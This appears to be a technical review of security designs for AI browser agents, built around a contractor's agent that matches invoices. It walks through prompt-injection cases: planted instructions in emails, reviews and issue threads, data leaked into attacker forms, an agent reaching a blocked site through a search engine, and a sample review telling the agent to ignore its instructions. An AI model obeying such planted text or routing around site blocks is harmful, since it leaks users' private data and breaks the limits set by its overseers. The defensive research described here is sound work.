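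The contractor can clear the login in ChatGPT's settings, for one site or for all of them. This deletes the browser's copy of the cookie, but if an attacker has already taken a copy, the site may accept it until it expires or the site cancels the session. When OpenAI retired Atlas, its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* asked administrators to remind users to handle cookie and session files as sensitive data. It is better for the client company to end the session at the finance application and the sign-on service, which it can do without access to the contractor's laptop or to OpenAI's computer.

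### Memory that carries an attack into the next session

Clearing cookies does not clear the agent's memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* described cookies, browser memories and ChatGPT memories as separate, and users controlled the two kinds of memory independently. The Codex extension can use saved memories while it works in Chrome if the user has turned memories on.

An agent's memory gives an attacker a way around a fresh session. An email might cause the contractor's agent to save false bank details for a supplier. A week later, the contractor starts a new task in a clean profile, and the agent supplies those details from memory. A filter that checks incoming web pages might miss them because they no longer come from a web page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents mix facts from earlier pages into later answers, which makes this attack plausible, although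 they did not plant an instruction.

Saved conversations may have the same effect. Anthropic keeps sessions from its extension's side panel in the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices. A reopened conversation could bring back text from a malicious page along with the useful work. For sensitive tasks, it is safer to turn memory off and start a new conversation in the new profile.

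### Signing in without showing the model the password

If the agent's browser starts without logins, somebody has to sign it in. Pasting the password into the chat puts it in the model's context, where a prompt injection can extract it. A credential broker, a program that holds the password and enters it on the login page, avoids this because the model never receives the password.

1Password, a company that makes a password manager, has published a detailed description of such a broker for Claude. It works in this order:

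1. The user pairs the Claude desktop app with 1Password, which checks the app's digital signature first. Each agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys.
2. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks for a credential and may give a reason. 1Password treats the whole request as an unverified claim.
3. The user sees which login Claude wants and approves it, picks another or refuses.
4. 1Password sends the approved login, encrypted, to its own browser extension. The extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login.
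5. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission worked. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes.

Claude receives the login's title, username and associated websites. The extension holds the password in memory until the task ends or the browser closes, for at most nine hours. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the feature is in beta on macOS and off by default for organisations.

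The pause in the fifth step matters because Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests showed that Claude for Chrome could read passwords that appeared on screen only as dots. The check in the fourth step protects against phishing. If an injection leads the agent to a copy of the finance application's login page at another address, the extension won't fill in the password. 1Password also removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab the agent controls, which should make it harder for a hijacked agent to reach other logins.

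Google and OpenAI keep passwords from the model too. Chrome asks the user before Google Password Manager signs the agent in, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types the password into a special form that sends it straight to the remote browser. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing before the form appears.

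None of this protects the session after login, when the agent acts with the contractor's authority. An attacker who takes control of the agent during that session can copy the company's accounts without the password. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and leaves it to the agent product's safeguards to control what the agent does on the site.

Keeping the password secret still limits the damage, because the attacker can't use it to log in again later or try it on other sites. Some sites also ask for the password again before a user changes security settings or adds a new payee. A captured agent can't pass that check without the user's help, but a user who has already approved several prompts that day may well approve another.

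### Stricter settings for people at higher risk

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further than any of the five arrangements. It turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and restricts web browsing to cached pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that most users don't need the mode and that it is meant for those who need more protection against advanced threats.

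Lockdown Mode has several gaps. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted text in an uploaded file or a cached page can still distort an answer. The mode leaves memory unchanged, and in company-managed workspaces it does not automatically disable every connected app. People with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. It also does not affect network access in Codex, so it may not restrain the Codex extension in a signed-in Chrome profile.

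Anthropic's and Microsoft's stricter settings instead limit which sites the agent can use. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health data, Claude in Chrome is off by default. If an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default policy. Even then, Anthropic recommends against using it on pages with regulated data, and its health data agreement with customers does not cover the extension. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) introduced a preview of Edge's Strict Mode, which requires the user to approve every site the agent uses. The contractor could approve only webmail, the finance application and the portal, but the agent would still have the contractor's full rights on the first two.

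## Limiting which sites the agent can read and act on

A separate profile keeps the agent out of ten of the contractor's accounts, but the agent can still open any public site and type what it has read into a form there. Limiting which sites it can use would prevent this. The simplest way is to write a list of sites in advance. Newer designs derive the list from the user's task, ask before data moves between sites, or check each request the browser sends.

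### Lists of allowed and blocked sites

Several vendors already restrict sites by default. *Agentic Browser Security*, a review by the security company Wiz, collects the restrictions they had documented by the end of 2025. Claude in Chrome blocked high-risk categories such as banking and used permissions for individual sites. Opera's Neon browser also blocked banking pages. Brave's agent could not open unencrypted pages, and the agent in The Browser Company's Dia browser could not visit new sites on its own. Wiz relied on the vendors' documentation, so its review doesn't show how well the restrictions work.

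A blocklist of banks helps the contractor more than the client company. The company's finance application may not be on the list, and a site that an attacker has just registered almost certainly isn't. An allowlist deals with both problems because the agent can open only approved sites.

Companies can set allowed and blocked addresses for Gemini's auto browse in Chrome through two policies named in Google's help page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*. Administrators can apply Chrome settings to user accounts as well as to enrolled browsers, so the client company could give the contractor a managed account and restrict the agent there without managing the laptop. The contractor could still run another agent in another browser. The help page says that auto browse is unavailable to managed users, but a Google announcement says that eligible Workspace users in the United States have it.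 A company should check whether its users have access before relying on the policies.

The software also has to enforce the site list on every page load, whether it starts with a command, a click or a redirect. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) discusses an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, in which text in a GitHub issue led the agent to read the user's private email address on the forum Hacker News and send it to the attacker. The researchers tried to prevent this in an open-source agent by stopping its "navigate" command from opening Hacker News, but the agent searched for the forum on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

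### How Chrome's Agent Origin Sets work

Fixed lists of sites are awkward when nobody knows in advance which sites a task will need. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) describes planning a family trip by comparing prices on different airline and hotel sites. An administrator can't list all of those sites, and the agent mostly needs to read them.

Google's answer is a design called Agent Origin Sets, which Parker described in December 2025. Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. Gemini can read content from a read-only origin, while on a read-writable origin it can also click and type. An origin joins a set as follows:

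1. The planner, which is the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes an origin.
2. A gating function judges whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. It receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly.
3. If the gating function approves, Chrome adds the origin to one of the two sets. For a site that the agent has not yet opened, this happens before the page loads.
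4. Chrome withholds content from origins outside the readable set, and the agent can act only on writable ones.

An attacker can still influence the gating function indirectly. The planner has read the malicious page, and the planner decides what to propose.

The limit on reading also applies to frames. If the contractor's webmail shows an advertisement from an unrelated origin, the contractor sees it but Chrome does not send it to the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered theft through such an advertisement possible. The limit would stop it because the planted instructions would never reach the agent. It would not stop instructions planted in an email, because the email belongs to the webmail's own origin.

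An agent can also leak data by requesting a web address that contains the data, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Parker describes this check as deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules without using a model. But a model does judge whether a new origin is relevant, including when a page tries to navigate there on its own.

Another model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action after the planner chooses it. The critic receives metadata about the action, but no unfiltered page content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

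Keeping web content away from the critic protects it from planted instructions but also leaves it with less information. It could probably detect that a password change is unrelated to matching invoices. It would be less likely to detect a match based on a forged invoice, since the contractor did ask for matches to be recorded.

Google tests these defences with automatically generated malicious sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker gives no attack success rates, so the case for Agent Origin Sets depends on their design.

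### What Chrome enforces so far

The first version was simpler than the design. Parker says that it tracked only the read-writable set. This fits the tests from early 2026, in which Chrome with Gemini read frames from other sites. Parker also says that Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks.

Chrome's public code shows how the browser handles new sites. The execution engine in Chromium (2025), which runs the agent's actions, checks page loads in tabs under the agent's control. In a copy from June 2026, it applied these rules in order:

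1. If the company's policy explicitly allows or blocks the address, Chrome follows the policy.
2. If the address is on a separate safety list, Chrome follows that list.
3. If neither applies and the new page has the same origin as the current one, it loads.
4. For any other page, Chrome checks whether the site is sensitive. If it is, Chrome asks the user or, in another configuration, blocks the page.
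5. If the site is not sensitive and the task already has permission for it, the page loads. For a new origin, Chrome can ask a server or the user to confirm.

Because the company's policy comes first, an administrator who puts a bank on the allowed list also removes the sensitive-site prompt at this stage. Switches in the code can weaken the last rule. One lets new origins load without confirmation, and another admits an origin even if the server has refused it, so that engineers can measure the check before enforcing it. The whole sequence also runs only if its Chromium feature flag is on, so finding a check in the code doesn't prove that it protects ordinary users.

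There is little evidence that Chrome has implemented the read-only set. In August 2026, the interface to Chromium's execution engine had a function for adding writable origins but none for adding read-only ones, though another part of the browser might keep that list. That month, Berschadski wrote that Chrome restricts the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not distinguish between reading and acting.

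### How the limits reduce the contractor's flows

An agent that can read *R* sites and act on *W* of them can carry data into each writable site from every other readable site, which gives *W* × (*R* − 1) cross-site flows. If the agent can act on every site it reads, there are 156 flows in the contractor's everyday browser and six in the separate profile.

Now suppose the agent can read webmail, the finance application and the supplier's portal but can act only on the finance application. This leaves 1 × 2 = 2 flows, from webmail to finance and from the portal to finance, and the task needs both. The agent can no longer email the company's accounts to a stranger, and it can't type them into an attacker's form unless the gating function makes that site writable.

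Two flows is the best case. In Google's design, clicking counts as acting, so an agent with read-only webmail can't click on an email to open it or type into the search box. The contractor could open the invoices and share those pages with the agent, but that would take the contractor time. If the agent has to search the mailbox itself, webmail must be writable, which raises the number of flows to 2 × 2 = 4 and lets the agent send email again. If the agent also has to click through the portal, the number returns to six. A version of Chrome that puts every approved site into a single read-write set would also leave six flows.

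Even a read-only site receives data from the agent, because the browser has to request its pages. The check on addresses should prevent the agent from putting an account balance in a request, but the operator of an approved site with many public pages could learn a little from which page the agent opens.

### SOPGuard asks before data crosses between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* presents SOPGuard, a defence that lets the agent visit sites freely but asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into another. The researchers built it into BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers that Lee and colleagues attacked.

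SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. When the model produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard has the model identify which earlier items it used and gives the new text all of their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, a pop-up shows the origins and the user approves or denies the action.

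For instance, the contractor's agent might read an invoice for £1,200 in webmail and a credit note for £300 on the supplier's portal. It calculates that the company owes £900, and that figure carries both the webmail and portal labels. When the agent tries to enter the figure in the finance application, SOPGuard first prompts the contractor for approval. The contractor's job is mostly such transfers, so legitimate work will trigger many of the prompts.

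Labelling everything the model writes with every origin it has seen would avoid relying on the model, but the researchers rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms. For example, once the agent had read one email, even copying a number between two pages of the finance application would trigger a prompt.

SOPGuard's evaluation compared the model's labels with labels assigned by people. The score was the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did less well, which suggests that SOPGuard may not suit weak models.

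The researchers also built SOPBench, a set of mostly synthetic web pages, to measure how often agents leak data between sites. One set of tests had no attacker. A page contained a frame showing private data from another site, and the user asked the agent to summarise the page and enter the summary in a text box on the same page. BrowserOS copied the private data into the page every time, with all three models the researchers tried.

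In the main tests, the agent first handled private data on one page, such as an email account or a pharmacy. It then did an unrelated task on another page, such as replying to a Reddit post, where an attacker had planted instructions to disclose that data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted.

BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on where the data came from. When another model refined the attacks over repeated attempts, it leaked data in 31% to 73% of runs. On Google Forms, even the unrefined attacks succeeded in at least 81% of runs, perhaps because forms are meant for collecting information. ChatGPT Atlas, which the researchers had to test by hand, leaked data in 99 of 150 runs across all the pages.

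SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's leak rate to zero, both with and without an attacker. A rate of zero means that SOPGuard interrupted every leak, but the user could still click "Approve", and the tests didn't measure how often people would. The tests also measured only data written into a page, so the result may not apply to data sent in a web address.

An attacker who knows about SOPGuard can also target the labels. The researchers planted text meant to convince the model that the malicious page was the only source of what it was about to write. In 100 test cases, handwritten versions of this text hardly raised the leak rate. Automatically refined versions raised it slightly and needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

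SOPGuard has an advantage over filters that look for malicious text because it doesn't need to recognise an attack. The researchers tested five such filters on the pages that received the leaked data, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site.

### ceLLMate limits what the agent can do within a site

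Agent Origin Sets and SOPGuard both treat an origin as a single unit, so they do not distinguish between recording a match in the finance application and changing a supplier's bank details there. Meng and colleagues designed ceLLMate to make that distinction.

It would be hard to limit what an agent does on a site by restricting its clicks, because a rule that forbids clicking at certain coordinates becomes useless when the page layout changes. But a click that changes something on the site normally makes the browser send an HTTP request, and the request's address and method often show what it does. On GitLab, a site for storing and managing code, adding an access key sends a particular type of request to a particular address, whichever button the agent used.

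ceLLMate uses this in five steps:

1. The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which translates patterns of HTTP requests into named actions such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder".
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow or deny those actions, or allow them under a condition.
3. The user describes the task. A language model predicts which sites it needs and selects the smallest sufficient set of policies. This model sees the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages.
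4. The user reviews and confirms the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it.
5. A browser extension intercepts the agent's requests and blocks those that the policies do not permit.

For the contractor, the finance application's sitemap could list viewing an invoice, recording a match and changing bank details as separate actions, and the policies could allow only the first two. This resembles the dedicated account with narrow rights, except that the limits can change with each task. However, the limits apply only in that browser, so an attacker who stole the session cookie could send forbidden requests from elsewhere.

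Conditions take some care to enforce. Suppose the agent may place an order on Amazon only if the total is below $50. It could get around the limit by placing two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders. The request that places the order doesn't include the total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page beforehand. An agent that changed the quantity and checked out immediately might be approved based on the old total, so the researchers slow down rapid actions.

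Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement on GitLab with goals from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on browser agents. They assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent and wrote scripts that carried out all 12 of the attacker's goals directly, because they considered WASP's own attacks too weak. In their replication, fewer than 17% of those attacks succeeded against any model. The goals included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker as a collaborator, while the user had only asked the agent to comment on or upvote an issue. ceLLMate selected policies for reading and writing issues and blocked all 12 scripts.

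This is good evidence that the enforcement works, since the scripts did not depend on fooling a model. But every goal required an action that the policies prohibited. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks, which mostly aim to make the agent post phishing or harassing comments, because posting a comment was a legitimate action there.

The test also provides little evidence about harder policy choices. In a separate benchmark of 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, three models chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Some selections allowed more than the task needed, which weakens security, and others omitted a necessary action, which stops the agent from finishing. A user who notices either mistake before the task starts can correct it.

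ceLLMate's biggest practical problem is that it needs the cooperation of websites. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, they say, users fall back to the protection they have today. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSocket traffic, which many sites use for live updates.

### What still gets through

The table applies the three designs to a captured agent in the contractor's everyday browser. It assumes that Google's full design is in place and lets the agent write only to the finance application, and that ceLLMate's policies let the agent read the three sites and record matches.

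| What the attacker tries | Agent Origin Sets | SOPGuard | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the contractor's bank | Blocked as irrelevant, or a prompt | Allowed | Blocked |
| Type the company's accounts into an attacker's form | Blocked unless the gating function makes the site writable | Prompt | Blocked |
| Forward a private email to a stranger | Blocked while webmail is read-only | Allowed | Blocked |
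| Replace a supplier's bank details with those in a forged email | Allowed unless the critic rejects it | Prompt | Blocked |
| Record a false match from a forged invoice | Allowed unless the critic rejects it | Prompt, as for a genuine match | Allowed |

The gating function can make mistakes. A malicious email might say that the supplier has moved its invoices to a new billing service. Real suppliers do this, so the attacker's site could look relevant. If Chrome made it writable, the agent could read four sites and act on two, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 flows, three of them into the attacker's site. One wrong decision would therefore allow as many flows as the separate profile did, and worse ones. ceLLMate avoids this problem by fixing the permitted sites before the agent reads anything. But if the supplier really had changed its billing service, the agent could not follow the link until the contractor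 changed the policy.

Leaks within a permitted site are harder to prevent. Suppose suppliers can read comments in the finance application. If an agent copies one supplier's prices into a comment for another supplier, it stays within a single origin, so SOPGuard doesn't prompt for approval. Zverev and colleagues fault SOPGuard for this gap, and more than half of their attacks succeeded against it when they let the attacker control the model's output. Agent Origin Sets would not block the comment either, because the finance application is both readable and writable, though the critic might. ceLLMate could block the comment if the sitemap treated commenting as a separate action and the task did not require it.

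None of the three designs reliably stops the false match. The agent has permission to read the email and record matches, and the request looks the same whether the invoice is genuine or forged. SOPGuard would ask for approval, but a contractor who had just approved 30 genuine matches would have little reason to stop at this one. Meng and colleagues leave such attacks to more detailed policies, checks in the application or other defences. For example, the finance application could refuse a match if the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file, but this would not catch an invoice that only inflates the amount.

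## Hiding untrusted and confidential page content from the agent

The contractor's agent has to read webmail, and anyone who knows the email address can send a message to it. A webmail page can therefore contain the operator's "Send" button, a stranger's message and the contractor's private correspondence, all from one origin, so a limit that applies to the whole origin can't separate them. The alternative is to label each part of the page by who wrote it and who may read it, and to hide the risky parts from the model.

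Zverev and colleagues use an online shop to illustrate the problem. If the agent trusts everything from the shop's origin, a planted review can trigger a purchase, but if it trusts nothing from that origin, the user has to approve every consequential click. Privacy raises the same difficulty, because public reviews and account details share the origin.

Their tests include an example of each mistake. On a mock social network, a direct message contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile. No data moved between sites, so SOPGuard never requested approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs. In a harmless task that required checking a discount on one site against a price on another, SOPGuard interrupted the agent every time.

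Clicks are no easier to classify than text, because the same command may follow a link or delete an account. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the web entanglement problem. To find out what a button does, a defence has to read the page around it, which may contain the attacker's text.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and chooses actions but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary program code stores whatever the quarantined model extracts under a name such as var_1, and the privileged model uses the name without receiving the value.

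For example, the contractor's planner could have the quarantined model extract the invoice number from an email as var_1, then type var_1 into the finance application's search box. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything.

This keeps planted instructions away from the planner, but the values the quarantined model returns can still be false. A malicious email could lead that model to return the attacker's bank account number, which the planner would then enter without seeing it. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness. As Willison explains, it turns the user's request into a series of steps in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of each step, so that data goes only where it should. This is a form of information-flow control, which labels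 data by how trusted it is and who may read it, and blocks actions that would violate the restrictions those labels set.

Such checks are easiest with tools that do one thing. A tool for sending email has a named recipient, and an email's headers show who sent it and who received it. A browser offers only general commands such as "click", and a page's only label is its origin. The planner also has to see the page to find the right button. The designs in this section therefore show the planner a page with some parts hidden or disabled, or only one piece of the page at a time.

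### How SPIDES labels a page

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, starts with a list of sites whose operators the user trusts. Those operators add two labels to the elements of their pages. The integrity label is "trusted" if the operator vouches for the content and "untrusted" if, say, a customer wrote it. The reader label lists who may receive the content, which can be the user alone, the user and certain sites, or the user and every site ("public").

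An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If no labelled element contains it, SPIDES treats it as trusted and public. SPIDES treats everything on any site not on the user's list as untrusted and public, whatever the site's operator claims.

The researchers' example is a shop page with three pieces of content:

- The heading "Aurora Buds, £79.00" is trusted and public.
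- A five-star review, which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and email an address at evil.io, is untrusted and public.
- The line "Saved card ••4471" is trusted, and its permitted readers are the user and shop.com.

The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, which covers everything the planner has seen so far. It starts as trusted and public. Let *c* be the context and *x* a piece of the page, and let *I* stand for a label's integrity and *R* for its set of readers. The harness hides *x* if either of these conditions is true:

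- *I*(*c*) = trusted and *I*(*x*) = untrusted
- *R*(*c*) ⊈ *R*(*x*), meaning that the context's current readers include someone who may not read *x*

At the start, the shop task's planner therefore receives the heading but gets "[var_2]" in place of the review and "[var_3]" in place of the card.

The planner can send a hidden variable to the quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable. It can also reveal a variable *x*, which makes the context untrusted if *x* is untrusted and changes the context's permitted readers from *R*(*c*) to *R*(*c*) ∩ *R*(*x*). After the planner reveals the card, the context is still trusted, but only the user and shop.com may read it. The label can only tighten, so once the planner has read a stranger's text, its context stays untrusted.

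### Two rules for actions

Before each action, the harness checks the context's label and the labels of any variables in the command. It uses two rules:

- **Trusted Action:** untrusted data must not influence a consequential action. The rule holds if *I*(*c*) = trusted and *I*(*v*) = trusted for every variable *v* in the command.
- **Permitted Flow:** private data may go only to permitted readers. For an action on site *s*, the rule holds if *s* belongs to *R*(*c*) and to *R*(*v*) for every variable *v* in the command.

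Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site must satisfy Trusted Action, because the action may use the user's account. SPIDES assumes the user could be signed in on any trusted site, since single sign-on and shared cookies make this hard for the harness to detect. Filling in a field without submitting it, or taking any action on a site outside the trusted list, needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. The agent may always look at a page but may never run its own code there. When an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user for approval.

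Suppose the shop page also has a "Buy" button. The table shows how the rules treat three actions, first after the planner has revealed the card and then after it has also revealed the review.

| Action | Card revealed | Card and review revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Buy" on shop.com | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Type the card digits into a field on shop.com | Allowed | Allowed, because shop.com is a permitted reader |
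| Type the card digits into a field on evil.io | Allowed | Needs approval |

In the last row, typing into evil.io is allowed before the planner reads the review, even though evil.io is not a permitted reader in either case. Typing has to satisfy only one rule, and Trusted Action holds at that point because no attacker has influenced the agent yet. The planner can therefore send private data anywhere until untrusted content is involved, when the rule about readers takes effect.

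Even with SPIDES, a planner could mistakenly copy private data from a frame into the surrounding page, as BrowserOS did in the SOPGuard tests, if the frame's operator had marked the data as trusted.

SPIDES stopped the leak on the mock social network in all 25 runs. When the planner revealed the malicious message, the planner's context became untrusted. The agent could still type the recovery address into the profile, because the address and the profile belonged to the same site and Permitted Flow held. But publishing the address required a click on "Save changes", which failed Trusted Action. This protection depends on Zverev and colleagues' assumption that filling in a field has no consequences until someone submits it. A site that saved the profile automatically would break that assumption.

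### What the MicroNet test found

The study uses its own benchmark, MicroNet, because existing ones lacked labelled pages and harmless tasks that move data between sites. MicroNet is a closed network of 28 websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, with 470 pages in total. It has 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks aim at an unauthorised action and half at private data.

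Fifty of the attacks plant an instruction. When one of these reached the main model, the test harness discarded the model's response and substituted a sequence of actions the attacker would want, so a model's resistance to prompt injection couldn't improve the result. The other six attacks plant false data that the task relies on. For these, the researchers used the models' real responses because they couldn't predict every question the agent would ask about the data.

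They compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with untrusted content masking (UCM), a design from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026). UCM also hides untrusted content, but it lets the planner see short answers from its quarantined model, such as a number or a "yes". The table shows the lowest and highest average attack success rates across five models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic.

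| Defence | 50 instruction attacks | 6 false-data attacks | All 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0–97.6% | 40.0–80.0% | About 58–96% |
| SOPGuard | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% | 53.2–73.2% |
| UCM | 0% | 43.3–63.3% | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% |

UCM's overall attack success rate is low largely because MicroNet has only six false-data attacks. About half of those succeeded, while UCM stopped every planted instruction. With equal numbers of each type, the rate would have been roughly 22% to 32%.

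SPIDES's score of zero also depends on how the researchers set up the test. They designed both the defence and the benchmark and labelled the pages themselves, so the test couldn't show what happens when a label is wrong. They also assumed an ideal user who refuses every request that an attacker has influenced, but a real contractor might approve some. SOPGuard was tested with the same ideal user and still did badly because it often didn't ask for approval.

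The researchers also tested a modified UCM whose quarantined model returns hidden variables, as in SPIDES. It too blocked all 56 attacks, and it never asked for approval. Hiding untrusted answers from the planner was therefore enough to stop these attacks. SPIDES adds a controlled way to reveal a value when the planner needs it to decide what to do.

### When a site supplies no labels

The guarantee depends on site operators labelling their pages correctly. If the contractor puts an unlabelled webmail site on the trusted list, every email there counts as trusted and public, so the planner's context label stays the same even when the planner reads a malicious invoice.

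If the contractor leaves the webmail off the list, SPIDES correctly treats the emails as untrusted, but it also treats them as public. Clicking "Send" on an untrusted site needs to satisfy only one of the two rules, and public data always satisfies Permitted Flow. A captured agent could therefore forward the contractor's private emails to a stranger without triggering a prompt.

Zverev and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that labelling would not greatly burden most operators because it resembles the accessibility information that sites already provide. The client company might label its finance application or ask the software supplier to do so, but it has no such influence over the contractor's webmail.

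A site may also label some of its content too broadly. Readers in SPIDES are whole sites, so a label can't allow one supplier but not another to see a price in the finance application.

### Who else could supply the labels

UCM normally relies on site owners too. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and found that 15 to 30 selectors (rules that pick out kinds of page element) covered all the untrusted content on each site.

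For sites that don't cooperate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the selectors. An attacker's text could mislead this model as well, so it received the page with all text removed. A post's title, for instance, was replaced by a note that 79 characters had been there. The model missed no untrusted content on Reddit. The reported figures imply that it missed about 7% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

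Prismata always uses a model to create the labels and needs no help from the site. For each button, link or field, the model receives only the user's task and the path to that element from the top of the page's HTML tree. A malicious review elsewhere on the page therefore can't affect the label on the "Reset password" button.

The path itself sometimes passes through content that a user wrote, so Prismata also reveals the path one level at a time and fixes each label before revealing the next. If it reaches a section called "Customer reviews", it labels everything inside as user content before the model reads any reviews. Nothing inside a section can have more privileges than the section itself.

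Villa and colleagues checked how often this could fail on 5,664 saved pages with 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of those pieces contained something an agent could click or fill in, and in 94 of these (8.7%) no heading or other clue came first. The researchers describe the remaining risk as about 0.1% of all the paths they sampled, but 8.7% is the better measure because most untrusted content contains nothing to click. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which should be harmless on a well-built site. Language models did the labelling, so the figures include their errors.

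Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script creates or changes each element as the page loads, without relying on site owners or models. It needs this record because browsers treat anything that an advertiser's script writes into a page as the site's own content. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard records missed 58.7% of third-party elements, including 90.3% of those that accept text. But INTACT's recording code runs alongside the page's scripts, so a malicious script could tamper with it unless browser makers built the recording into the browser.

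He uses this result to criticise UCM and Prismata, arguing that a site owner can't label everything in advance when outside scripts add content later, and that labels from a model depend on the kind of judgement that attackers exploit. His first objection seems to apply to SPIDES as well. If an advertiser's script adds an element where the operator has put no label, SPIDES treats it as trusted by default.

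INTACT also misses some untrusted content because it trusts everything the site's own servers and scripts deliver, including customer reviews in a shop and a stranger's email in the contractor's webmail. Recording scripts works well for advertisements and embedded services, but labels from the site's operator would better identify what its users wrote. A browser could use both methods.

### What the agent may do with labelled content

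In UCM, the planner picks a hidden element, sends a question about it and specifies the answer type, which can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from at most ten options. It can send up to five questions about each element per task. An answer of "yes" or "29.99" can't contain an instruction to visit a website. If a task needs free text, such as a contributor's name, the user has to approve the text before it reaches the planner.

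A short answer can still be wrong in a way that helps an attacker. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to invite someone called Marko to a project named "dotfiles". The planner can't see the project names, so it queries the quarantined model about each one and acts on the first "yes". If an attacker's project gets that model to answer "yes", Marko is invited to the wrong project. In the contractor's case, a forged invoice could falsely state that it matches an entry in the finance application. SPIDES would ask before recording that match, because the decision depends on an untrusted email, but UCM would not. UCM also has no rule about where private data may go.

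Prismata removes content that the task doesn't need and disables controls outside the task's scope. In the contractor's webmail, it might leave the emails readable but disable "Forward" and "Reply". The planner still reads the emails in full, so a malicious email can hijack it. The attacker could then use only the controls that the task requires, but those include the button that records a match. Villa and colleagues say Prismata isn't meant to stop such attacks. Prismata's checks apply to actions on page elements, but the agent also has navigation commands, so it isn't clear that Prismata would prevent a hijacked agent from sending data in a web address.

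INTACT shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's task and a record of the actions chosen so far, which contains no text from other elements. The model's decision applies only to the current element, and only if that kind of element permits the action. The harness also asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party.

Iqbal demonstrates the effect on a mock checkout page where a payment company has added an invisible field to its card form. The field's placeholder asks for the names of the items in the shopping basket. A planner that reads the whole page types the names into the field. INTACT's planner can't, because it doesn't see the basket when it decides what to do with the field.

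The same restriction makes INTACT a poor fit for the contractor. Matching invoices mostly means comparing values in different parts of a page, which INTACT's planner can't do. INTACT also plans for one page at a time, so its guarantees don't cover an attack that begins in webmail and continues in the finance application.

### How far the tests support each design

The other three designs faced different attacks from those in MicroNet, so the success rates below don't rank the defences.

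| Design | Source of the labels | What the harness enforces | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | Site operators | Trusted Action and Permitted Flow | About 58–96% | 0% |
| UCM | Site owners, or a model that sees no text | Short typed answers about hidden content | 17% | 0% |
| Prismata | A model that sees one path at a time | Removed content and disabled controls | 85.5% | 0.7% |
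| INTACT | A record of which script wrote what | Actions only on the element in view, with consent for third parties | 73.1% | 12.8%, all held for consent |

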